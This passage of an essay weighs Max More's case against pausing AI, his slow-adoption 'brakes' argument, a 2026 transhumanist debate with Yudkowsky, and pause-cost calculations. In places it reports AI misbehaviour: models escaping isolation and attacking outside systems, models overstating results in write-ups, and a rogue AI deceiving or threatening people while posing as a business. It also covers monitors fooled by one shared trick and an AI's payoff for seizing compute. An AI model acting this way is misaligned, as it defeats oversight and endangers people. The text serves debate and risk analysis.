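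An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument is. Suppose each new design has a 2% chance of being a breakthrough. If companies can try 100 designs, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If regulators allow only ten, it falls to 18%. But variance also produces unusually bad results. If each design has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, trying 100 carries a risk of about 10%, compared with 1% for ten. A market can discard a bad product and reward a better one only if people survive the bad one. This hardly matters for most technologies, because no single product can kill everyone.

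More broke with e/acc over its injunction to follow the "will of the universe", by which Beff meant a thermodynamic tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding and using energy. Even if this tendency exists, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it along. Bodies also tend to wear out and die, and More had spent his adult life trying to stop that. A civilisation of machines with no people in it might use energy very efficiently, so someone who takes the injunction literally has no particular reason to mind if humans disappear.

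More proposed his own version, "long/acc" or longevity accelerationism, which treats life extension as the main reason for speed. Anyone who wants speed for that reason has to care whether people survive to benefit from it, so long/acc is a safer creed than the thermodynamic one, though it leaves open how much risk to take. London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed More, describes him as wary of any attempt to impede or regulate technologies that enhance people. He was wary, but in 2023 he had also asked for AI companies to remain liable for harm and had opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, a position that a pure accelerationist would find hard to accept.

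Giulio Prisco, who met More through the Extropians list in the late 1990s, was less critical. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, published on Turing Church, he more or less agreed with everything Verdon had said in a recent video, and recalled how much extropy had excited him in the 1990s. He liked Verdon's remark that e/acc is a framework anyone can adapt. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed one adaptation, "d/acc", which favours speeding up defensive technologies in particular, and Prisco planned to watch for others. Prisco had once found the Extropians' timetables unrealistic, but says recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about them.

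### A signatory who shared More's worries

Nell Watson, an AI ethics specialist who works on standards with the engineering association IEEE, was among the first to sign the pause letter, though she accepted several of More's premises. In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, she agreed that activism had held back nuclear power, which she considers very safe and clean. She also thought Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, could have prevented millions of deaths and cases of blindness. She admitted that unscrupulous developers were unlikely to obey a moratorium, and that hobbyists were already building AI tools on their own.

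She signed anyway because she expected both nuclear power and engineered crops to recover, but thought AI on its present course would probably end civilisation as we know it and might wipe out humanity. More's idea of existential opportunity tends to blur this distinction between delay and extinction. Her argument is weak in treating the losses from delay as temporary, because a child who went blind for lack of Golden Rice doesn't recover when regulators change their minds.

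Watson also suggested how a pause might be enforced. If irresponsible development became a serious taboo, cloud companies might refuse to rent computers to anyone who broke the pause, and governments might later agree on a treaty. Treaties on nuclear tests, acid rain and the ozone layer had worked before. Losing cloud access would seriously hinder a start-up, but it would matter much less to a company or state with its own data centres.

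Her best example concerns learning from mistakes. In 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while experimenting on a plutonium core at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. His friend Louis Slotin watched him die, kept doing similar experiments by hand despite warnings, and was killed by the same core the following year. More's principle depends on people correcting their behaviour after an error, but Slotin did not, even though he was an expert and had seen the error at close range. Los Alamos did learn, but only after the second death, when it moved such experiments to remote control.

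### Bostrom and the risk of never

In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI. He saw a small but growing chance that excessive fear would lead to a permanent ban, and he expressed some regret about having focused on the dangers.

Supporters of fast AI development welcomed Bostrom as a convert. They exaggerated, since he had spent most of the interview on the risks and still thought the world was not worried enough. Yudkowsky also believes that never building superintelligence would be a great loss. Bostrom differed from him mainly in thinking that a temporary stop might unintentionally become permanent. If that is likely, people can be much less confident that they could still build AI after a pause, and More's complaint about a pause becomes stronger.

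Bostrom also cared about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. He would prefer AI to come before radical advances in synthetic biology and nanotechnology, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from both. Suppose biology and nanotechnology each carry a 5% chance of extinction and AI carries 10%. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is

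1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 19%

If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the total risk is 10%. On these numbers, waiting is safer only if the extra time cuts the risk from AI to below 0.3%.

This result depends on AI being the only good protection. If better vaccines, air filters and laboratory controls can reduce the other two risks to 1% each, waiting is worthwhile once it lowers the AI risk from 10% to about 8%, which seems much more achievable. The result also depends on AI not making engineered plagues easier to create before it can stop them. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

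### What each would have let a laboratory do

A laboratory that wanted to train a model far larger than GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 would have faced very different rules depending on which of these people's preferred policies applied. The table includes David Wood, who criticised More that June.

| Person | Preferred policy | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | An indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs | Nothing |
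| Watson | A pause, with audits and perhaps a treaty | Wait at least six months |
| Wood | Rules in advance for AI that could cause ruin | Train it after satisfying a regulator |
| Bostrom | More caution, but no permanent ban | Unclear, since he proposed no specific rule |
| Hanson | Strict liability, with extra damages for near misses | Train it once insured |
| More | Existing law, clarified where necessary | Train it, and answer in court for any harm |
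| Metzger's Alliance | No new agency or licence, and punishment for people who misuse AI | Train it and release it for anyone to download |

On liability, More is closer to Hanson than to Metzger's Alliance, even though More and the Alliance both disliked regulators and spoke well of accelerationism. Hanson and More would make a developer pay when its system goes wrong, while the Alliance, in its manifesto, instead blames users who misuse a system.

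Hanson and More are willing to rely on lawsuits because both expect AI to develop gradually enough for courts to keep up. That condition is hard to meet. If a serious injury case takes three years and a laboratory releases a new model every six months, the verdict will concern a model six generations old.

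## More's argument that superintelligence will arrive slowly, 2025

Max More would leave AI's failures mostly to the courts, which need time. In 2025 he began a series of essays arguing that they will probably have enough. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. The essays develop the idea of a surge, a fast but uneven change that society spreads over years, from his exchanges of 1998 and 2002.

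Sam Altman of OpenAI had just claimed nearly the opposite. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that John Clark (2025) forwarded to an online discussion group on 11 June, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that digital superintelligence was close. He also remarked that life was still much less strange than one might expect, since people still died of disease and no robots walked the streets. More's brakes offer an explanation for why life had changed less than expected.

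### Four brakes

More's economic argument is that the cost of fitting a new technology into an economy full of old equipment and business models will slow the arrival of superintelligence. His example is electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories made their largest gains from electricity only in the 1920s. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Few owners would tear down a sound building to do that, so better motors alone would not have sped up the change much.

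More argues that organisations' procedures and incentives slow the adoption of new technology. His example is customer-management software, which is useful only if salespeople enter their leads in a shared database. If a salesperson on commission shares a good lead, a colleague may earn the money from it, so the best leads stay in private notebooks until the company changes how it pays people. An AI that assesses insurance claims could face similar problems. It saves little time if a manager still has to sign every decision, and staff who expect it to replace them have no reason to teach it the awkward cases.

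Laws and customs slow new technology. They differ between countries, so a developer who has satisfied one regulator may have to start again with the next. When he debated More, Kurzweil replied that such obstacles are like stones in a stream, and the water flows around them. He thought the restrictions on stem-cell research had pushed scientists to look for ways of turning one type of cell directly into another. He was largely right about the science, because in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. But treatments that use the method have taken far longer to reach patients, as More would expect.

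The psychological brake is distrust and habit. More blamed these for many dot-com failures around 2000, when companies had planned on customers changing their behaviour a lot. Webvan, an American online grocer, went bankrupt in 2001, about twenty years before ordering groceries online became common.

The same arithmetic applies to all four. If a fraction *f* of a process can go *s* times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process speeds up by

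1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, with three years for research and nine for trials, approval and persuading doctors. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, the total only falls to a little over nine years.

The formula assumes that the slow part stays slow, but in 2002 More did not think it would. He expected people to eventually learn how emotions and social processes work, after which these would no longer slow progress. He added that Kurzweil's curves might exaggerate the early progress and understate the last stages, when practice catches up with technology. This matters for safety because if several constraints disappear late and together, the last stages of the surge could be much more abrupt than the first.

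Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether human-level AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology, and only secondarily about the machines. That describes More and Kurzweil well. They looked at the same inventions, but More noticed how long each took to spread, while Kurzweil noticed that the delays were shrinking. Since 2025, there has also been evidence beyond the historical record.

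### How slow adoption could replace a pause

The brakes matter to the argument over a pause because they might provide the same thing, time to find and correct errors, without anyone having to forbid anything. Prisco reports More's view that adoption often follows a slow S-curve, which starts gently, steepens and then levels off. Suppose 1% of hospitals use an AI that recommends doses of medicine, and the share *p* after *t* years is

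*p* = 1 / (1 + 99 × *e*^(−*k* × *t*))

where *k* sets the speed. If the AI takes ten years to reach half of all hospitals, *k* is about 0.46. A serious fault that engineers discover after two years is then present in about 2.5% of hospitals. If the AI reaches half of them in one year, *k* is about 4.6, and the same fault is in 99% of hospitals by the time anyone discovers it.

This is a real benefit, but the pause letter was about training, and the brakes mostly affect models that already exist. A hospital's slowness, for example, does not slow a training run.

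Inertia also slows the legislatures, courts and safety agencies that have to fix problems, because they too have old procedures and awkward incentives. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of progress compressed into a decade. Some things would speed up much more than others, a problem they call "asymmetric acceleration". Leaders had thirteen days to settle the Cuban missile crisis. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 31 hours, but their committees would have worked no faster and they would have needed as much sleep.

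More's argument makes a pause less necessary, but it also weakens his objection to one. If hospitals and regulators are what hold up new medicine, a six-month pause in training would cause fewer deaths than he feared, because doctors could spend that time learning to use the models they already have. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, Ralston (2026) uses this argument to support halting work on self-improving AI. Ralston writes that the benefits of today's models are only beginning to reach people, so people should concentrate on spreading them.

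More's case depends a good deal on whether he means how fast AI gains ability, how fast businesses adopt it, or how much it speeds up AI research. AI can gain ability quickly while businesses adopt it slowly. It can also gain ability quickly through human effort, without yet doing much to speed up AI research itself. The evidence from 2026 differs for each of the three.

### Ability: the mathematics results

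On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite, and a computer has checked the proof. Their work took about 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

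The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, but they still turned it into a complete proof in under four days. In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its computer-checkable version to the next day.

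These results are strong evidence against More's 1998 argument that a community of human researchers can match a single fast mind. He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift progress, but no sudden break. OpenAI quickly assembled a community of fast minds.

But fewer things slow progress in mathematics than in almost any other field. A proof needs no patients, factory or licence, and a computer can check it overnight. The results are therefore excellent evidence that AI's abilities can advance very fast, but poor evidence of how soon AI will change a hospital. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related point in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He writes that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI may have come a long way on some and much less far on others, so he doubts there will ever be a single moment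 to call the Singularity. This fits More's picture of uneven progress. Uneven progress can still be dangerous, though, because an AI that was superb at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks.

More also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by a writer who expects another kind of AI to replace language models, nevertheless concludes that superintelligence may not be far away. It estimates that the new kind would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. A team of thirty could do that in a year, and outsiders would notice little beforehand. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual, and the history of language models doesn't support it, since they needed an enormous amount of research and computing. Still, doubts about today's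 models are a reason to expect slow progress only if one also thinks their replacement will take a long time to develop.

### AI research: what Epoch AI found

A runaway would require AI to speed up AI research, and More treats this as an open question. A reader of the August essay quoted back to him a line in which he asked whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow once AI reached the human level, and whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding the explosion. The second question is surprising from an opponent of the pause, because "avoiding the explosion" sounds like something people would have to do on purpose.

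The social brakes More describes have little effect inside a laboratory. The company that builds the AI is also its first user, so it can use the AI to develop the next model without an outside customer or a regulator's permission. If anything slows this process, it will probably be the difficulty of the research or the supply of chips.

So far the difficulty of the research has held it back quite a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested two models for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew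 of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

This supports More's old claim that faster thinking is not enough without better ideas. But one training method is a narrow test, and research also involves a lot of programming, which AI now does very well. Suppose researchers used to spend 60% of their time on engineering and 40% on choosing ideas and judging results. If AI does the engineering ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the formula for the drug gives a speed-up of about 2.2, so a year's research takes about five and a half months. Even if engineering took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 until AI also got better at ideas.

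Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains the academic version of this objection to runaway self-improvement. Even if a system is excellent at most of the work of improving itself, its progress is limited by whatever part it can't speed up. Chips may be one such part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could make computing more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. That would be the kind of economic constraint More has in mind, and it would directly slow AI research, much more at small laboratories than at rich ones.

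*the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes other researchers' conclusion that even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold, the combined research effort of people and AIs would still grow far faster than before. Whether this holds depends on what slows down and how fast it was growing. If an effort that now grows tenfold each year grew at a hundredth of that rate, it would take a century to grow tenfold. That is about 2.3% a year, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

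People inside the laboratories have become less willing to rely on natural limits to slow AI. In a talk from May, *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) said he expected AI to improve much faster than most people think and perhaps eventually to build itself. In September his colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laboratories to slow down deliberately. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing the risks needed time to catch up. About 1,337 employees of the main Western laboratories have since asked the US government to help pace progress.

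They can see models that outsiders can't, which is a reason to take them seriously, but their companies might also gain if everyone slowed down while they were ahead. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has chaired Humanity+, called the appeal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He noted that Altman and Elon Musk had quickly endorsed it and that the White House had pushed back. Whatever his motives, Amodei would have little need to ask for a slower pace if More's brakes were already slowing gains in ability.

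### Adoption: the productivity figures

More's argument is strongest on adoption. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

A reader of More's August essay had written that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year), and asked whether technology was accelerating at all. In a reply that appears to be More's, the writer agreed that there was no trend towards faster growth. AI might change that, the writer added, "but so far we have seen no sign".

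More than a year later, there is still not much of a productivity boom. In the quarter when AI agents solved Navier–Stokes, productivity growth was 2.1%. That is better than the 1.3% a year that the reader's figures give for 2005 to 2020, but it only matches the average for the decades after the Second World War.

Part of the reason is that even a very useful tool has a modest effect on average productivity. If AI halves the time people need for a tenth of all work, output per hour rises by about 5%, and if this takes five years it adds only 1% a year. Companies also have to reorganise their work around AI before they gain anything, which can hold measured productivity down at first. This reorganisation is slow, even though hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a few years, far faster than households took up electricity.

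The reader also claimed that in any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, the earlier one had faster growth. The reader's own figures contradict this, because they imply growth of only about 6% in the five years from 1985 and then 39% in the fifteen years from 1990. If each five-year period had been slower than the one before, growth over those fifteen years could not have been much more than 20%. The increase came from the computer boom, which More himself uses as an example of delay because it arrived only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised around the machines. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the brakes are working now. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, because productivity figures looked equally poor shortly before the computer boom.

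### An AI that nobody has to adopt

Most of More's brakes depend on people withholding consent, such as a factory owner who won't rebuild, a salesperson who won't share leads, a regulator who won't sign or a customer who doesn't trust the product. An AI that acts against its makers' wishes doesn't need any of these people to agree. The Australian government's slow procurement rules offered no protection in the Medicare breach. Ralston writes that several leading laboratories have reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacking outside systems. He adds that a model could multiply into thousands or millions of identical copies, too many for people to keep up with.

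Slow organisations may even make such an attack easier. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new technology is also likely to be slow to install security fixes and to run old software that nobody dares to replace.

Some of the constraints would still apply because, as More argued in 1998, even a superintelligence would need money and cooperation. An AI that wanted to do without people would need power stations, chip factories and robots, and at first it would have to pay, deceive or threaten people into building and running them. That could take years, but the delay would help only if people realised what was happening, and an AI with such a plan would have good reason to look like a successful business. An attack on computer networks would need hardly any construction.

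Slow adoption also provides a protection that More could stress further. An AI can't use a power grid to harm people if the grid's operators have never connected the AI to it. The less of the economy AI runs, the less a rogue system can take over from the inside. This is a good argument for the rule More proposed in 2023, that nobody should connect powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because the protection weakens as organisations overcome their inertia and adopt AI, which More wants them to do.

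### More's latest views

More has grown more cautious about the near future, while his old friend Prisco has grown more hopeful. According to Prisco's summary of their recent conversation, More attributed the slow S-curve to regulation and culture. Both acknowledged that AI now helps with mathematical proofs and that Waymo's driverless cars are in commercial service. The cars illustrate More's point, because Google started the project in 2009, and long after the cars could drive themselves through a city, most people in the world still had no way to ride in one.

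He doesn't regard this as good news, because he still wants an end to ageing. He told Prisco that the breakthroughs in biology might not come in time for their generation. He recommended biostasis, his preferred word for cryonics, as a backup for anyone who wants to see the future.

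## The January 2026 debate and the deaths a delay might cost

Max More and Yudkowsky had been arguing about superintelligence since 1998. They argued about it again on 9 January 2026, joined by Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, at an unmoderated Zoom event hosted by Humanity+. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that the AI debate had shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

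Most of the published accounts come from people who had already taken a side. Giulio Prisco, who wrote Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp. The Human+ AI Project, Vita-More's site, calls Yudkowsky's position extreme. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) has the most detail but is unsigned. Its account of the main positions matches Prisco's.

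### Yudkowsky's case against black boxes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Yudkowsky argues that companies train an AI model until it performs well and end up with a "black box" whose behavior nobody understands well enough to explain. If such a system became superintelligent, nobody could check its goals, and he thinks they would almost certainly be incompatible with human survival.

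More asked whether this danger came from today's language models or from any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that every black-box method leads to much the same trouble, and that developers would have to go "very white box", building from parts they understood, before the outlook improved. He had once hoped to do this himself with "Friendly AI", a clean design from scratch. He now considers that project a failure, and after watching how people handled black-box systems, he doubts they would handle white-box ones safely either.

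Some researchers try to read what happens inside models. Yudkowsky compared this to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. The comparison is less discouraging for models that come before superintelligence, because reading a weaker opponent's mind is a large advantage and might show people that they should stop.

Prisco objected that people are black boxes too, and that even old friends surprise us. But a person who turns out badly has roughly as much power as anyone else, and billions of others can help stop him. Other participants expected people to use language models to build a more transparent successor that reasons like a scientist. Someone would still have to check that the successor matched what they had asked the opaque models to build.

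Max More thought Yudkowsky's scenarios were compelling stories with endings that Yudkowsky had fixed in advance. He asked why many AIs with different training, under different pressures, would all turn against people, and why none of them would settle for "good enough" or trade one aim against another. The Human+ AI Project makes a similar complaint about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them. It argues that the example assumes rigid goals, ignores oversight and presents a possibility as a certainty.

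Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals doesn't matter. He argued that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with one unfriendly goal would. Bill Gates wants many things, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This answers the point about rigid goals but not More's question about why so many AIs would turn on people. Gates doesn't kill strangers for their houses, partly because he would gain little and the police would try to stop him. An unfriendly AI's actions would likewise depend on what it could gain and who could stop it.

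Sandberg offered a more hopeful comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who care about much else, so he suggested that AIs might also develop richer values than their makers intended. But this comparison puts people in the place of natural selection, which lost control of what it produced. Yudkowsky called nature wonderful but also horrifying, and didn't want to bet on a similar accident.

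Max More added that language models were running out of good training data. Even if the shortage keeps them from reaching superintelligence, Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any other black-box AI that replaced them.

### Layers of imperfect protection

Sandberg disagreed with both men. He took the danger seriously but thought people might get by with safety engineers' Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of safeguards has holes but an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. Yudkowsky replied that his book's title was not "like it might maybe possibly kill you". Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

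Suppose four independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions. Only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through all four, but over 10,000 such actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Two more safeguards reduce that chance to about 1%. This is a strong case for adding safeguards, as long as their failures are independent. But an intelligent opponent looks for weaknesses, and if the AIs that monitor it are copies of one model, a trick that fools one may fool them all.

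The optimists also wanted a "technological immune system" of defensive tools, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI abuses. Sandberg said this approach works for computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep tolerable without central control, but that nobody has a market solution for nuclear weapons. He placed AI somewhere between the two.

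Yudkowsky doubted that defences would keep up, and cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured this, but it shows how a slow trend could become dangerous. If the saying were true, the required IQ would fall from 160 to 145 in 22 and a half years. On the usual IQ scale and with today's population, the number of people able to destroy the world would rise from about 260,000 to about 11 million.

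Sandberg's worry was more concrete. According to Stellar Moments, he told the others that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with a language model's help, and that when he showed the work to a biosecurity researcher, the researcher was dismissive at first and then went pale. The account leaves out whether he had done any laboratory work or only made a plan, and the story is much more alarming if he had done laboratory work.

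### A treaty backed by bombs

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that built superintelligence anyway. He described a scenario in which the United States and China agree that nobody may build it, and North Korea breaks the ban. The two powers then destroy North Korea's data centres with conventional bombs because they fear AI more than nuclear weapons. He would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

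The example shows how much he is willing to risk, since North Korea has nuclear weapons. It is also the easy case, in which the two strongest countries agree and a much weaker one cheats. If China or the United States cheated, the other would have to bomb a great power or let the treaty collapse.

More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development everywhere, which would itself threaten human freedom. Sandberg was more favourable, pointing out that even dull hundred-page treaties that hardly anybody reads have a lot of influence on how states behave. But he thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while enriching uranium takes a huge plant. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors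 can find a building with 100,000 chips by its electricity use, but 100 chips fit in one room. A treaty that began with inspections of a few large sites might therefore end with the kind of surveillance More feared.

### Alignment as a two-way relationship

Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people also make some allowance for what AIs prefer. She argued that AIs express preferences whether or not they are conscious, and that this may be enough to give them a moral claim on us. She also thought it was prudent, because every relationship needs some slack and traders who take all they can from each deal soon run out of partners. Mindplex goes further, warning that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves and that peace has to rest on trade and mutual concessions. Hanson's version of coexistence relies more on property law and less on goodwill.

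Developers can train a model to express almost any preference, which is a problem for the moral argument. A company that disliked regulation could train its models to express a preference against being regulated.

The prudential argument is better, but it works mainly while the AI is weak. Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as it can get and has a 5% chance of seizing all of it. An honest offer of 10% of the computing power is worth more to it than trying to seize it all, so it has a reason to accept and behave. Once its chance of success rises to 50%, the same offer is worth much less than trying to seize everything. People would therefore have to make such bargains early, and the bargains would last only if the AI valued keeping its word after it no longer needed to.

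"We're all good people," Vita-More told the other three. "We're not aligned." Prisco liked this remark and thinks misalignment is one of the engines of progress, which is often true among old friends who have no power to destroy one another.

The debate began with the question of consciousness. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who introduced the event, believes language models are already conscious and mentioned the million or more people who use them as therapists. This use is evidence that people find the models good listeners. In a commentary before the debate, Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not anyone proved it. Prisco found this prediction encouraging, but treating AIs as conscious is also dangerous, because people will be slower to switch off a system they regard as a friend.

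Vita-More planned a further discussion of two-way alignment with More, Voss, Ben Goertzel and others. One planned topic was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it by working with them. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Because the AI still defers to the person, the method is closer to ordinary alignment than to a bargain between two parties.

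### Where they gave ground

Yudkowsky's largest concession was that he has "some hope" for making humans smarter. Sandberg has long championed whole brain emulation, which is running a copy of a human brain as software. Yudkowsky could imagine a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people who cautiously improve one of the group, check what has changed, and work towards superintelligence or a solution to alignment. He reasoned that many humans start out friendly and that people can tell whether they have made a human smarter, but that an infant AI that gives the right answers today may not be on our side once it is vastly smarter. The technology for this doesn't exist yet, so the plan still requires a very long halt to ordinary AI.

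More did not claim that the risk was zero. He also complained that AI systems had started flattering users, calling every question brilliant and then looking for evidence that the user is right. His complaint gives some support to Yudkowsky's view, because it suggests that companies can train a chatbot to please people when they meant to make it helpful. They could make a similar mistake with a far more capable system.

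Yudkowsky thought the four of them had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". They all want humanity to survive, but More's main argument against delay also depends on a value judgment about how much the people alive today count compared with everyone who might come later.

### How many lives a pause might cost

More told the others that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help prevent it. On this view, stopping AI also kills people. He had earlier called the end of ageing an existential opportunity. *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) gives the usual figure for the toll of delay, around 100,000 deaths from ageing a day.

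If *d* people die of ageing each day, a pause lasts *t* days and *N* people are alive, the pause costs a share of them equal to

*d* × *t* / *N*

At 100,000 deaths a day, a six-month pause would cause about 18 million deaths (100,000 × 182.5), or 0.22% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Extinction would kill all of them, so the pause would save more living people than it kills if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.22 percentage points. A ten-year pause would cause about 365 million deaths and would have to reduce the chance by about 4.5 points.

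Whether 0.22 percentage points is a large reduction depends on the initial risk. If the risk is 3.9%, the median AI expert's figure in the study that prompted Hanson's conversations, a six-month pause would have to remove about 6% of it, a modest amount. If the risk is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure, the pause would have to remove more than half of it, which is hard to believe six months could do. A ten-year pause would not be justified on either estimate, because the reduction required would exceed the entire risk. For Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain, a ten-year pause would be well worth it if safety research made even slow progress.

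The calculation assumes that AI ends ageing as soon as it arrives, but treatments would need years of trials. The trials alone don't reduce the deaths from a pause, because if they always take ten years, pausing AI for six months also postpones their end by six months. Whether AI will end ageing at all matters much more. If the chance is only 50%, the expected deaths from the pause halve and the threshold falls to 0.11 points. More's own doubts about today's AI, which Turing Church reported, are a reason to use a threshold below 0.22 points.

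A second assumption is that each day of pause delays the cure by one day. The delay would be shorter if laboratories caught up afterwards, or if biologists kept working with existing tools, as the pause letter would have allowed. It could also be much longer. If a six-month pause had a 1% chance of turning into a fifty-year ban, the average delay would be about a year, and the threshold would double to 0.44 points.

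The calculation also leaves out future people. Anyone who gives them even a little weight will accept a much longer pause, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing and a delay would not.

The 0.22% is an average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, so she gains from a six-month pause that cuts the risk from AI by as little as 0.04 percentage points. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the year and would need a cut of about 2.5 points to gain. The same pause could therefore benefit the 20-year-old and harm the 80-year-old, even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

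### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom made a much more elaborate calculation a few weeks after the debate, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day from all causes without superintelligence. He wrote that one could equally reverse Yudkowsky and Soares's title and say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

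He started with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

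Oddly, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would also pass under this simple model, because Bostrom allows the risk to be the expected share of people who die. He introduced the model only as a starting point, and most of the paper concerns when to launch.

In the timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances, so a launch after *t* years carries a risk of *P*(*t*) = *p*₀ × *e*^(−*r* × *t*). The expected number of remaining years of life is

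*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀ × *t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀ × *t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, for those who are still alive if it goes well. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

or immediately, if that comes out negative. In plain terms, people should wait as long as another year of safety research saves more of them than the year's ordinary deaths take away. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong gives these results, among others:

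| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
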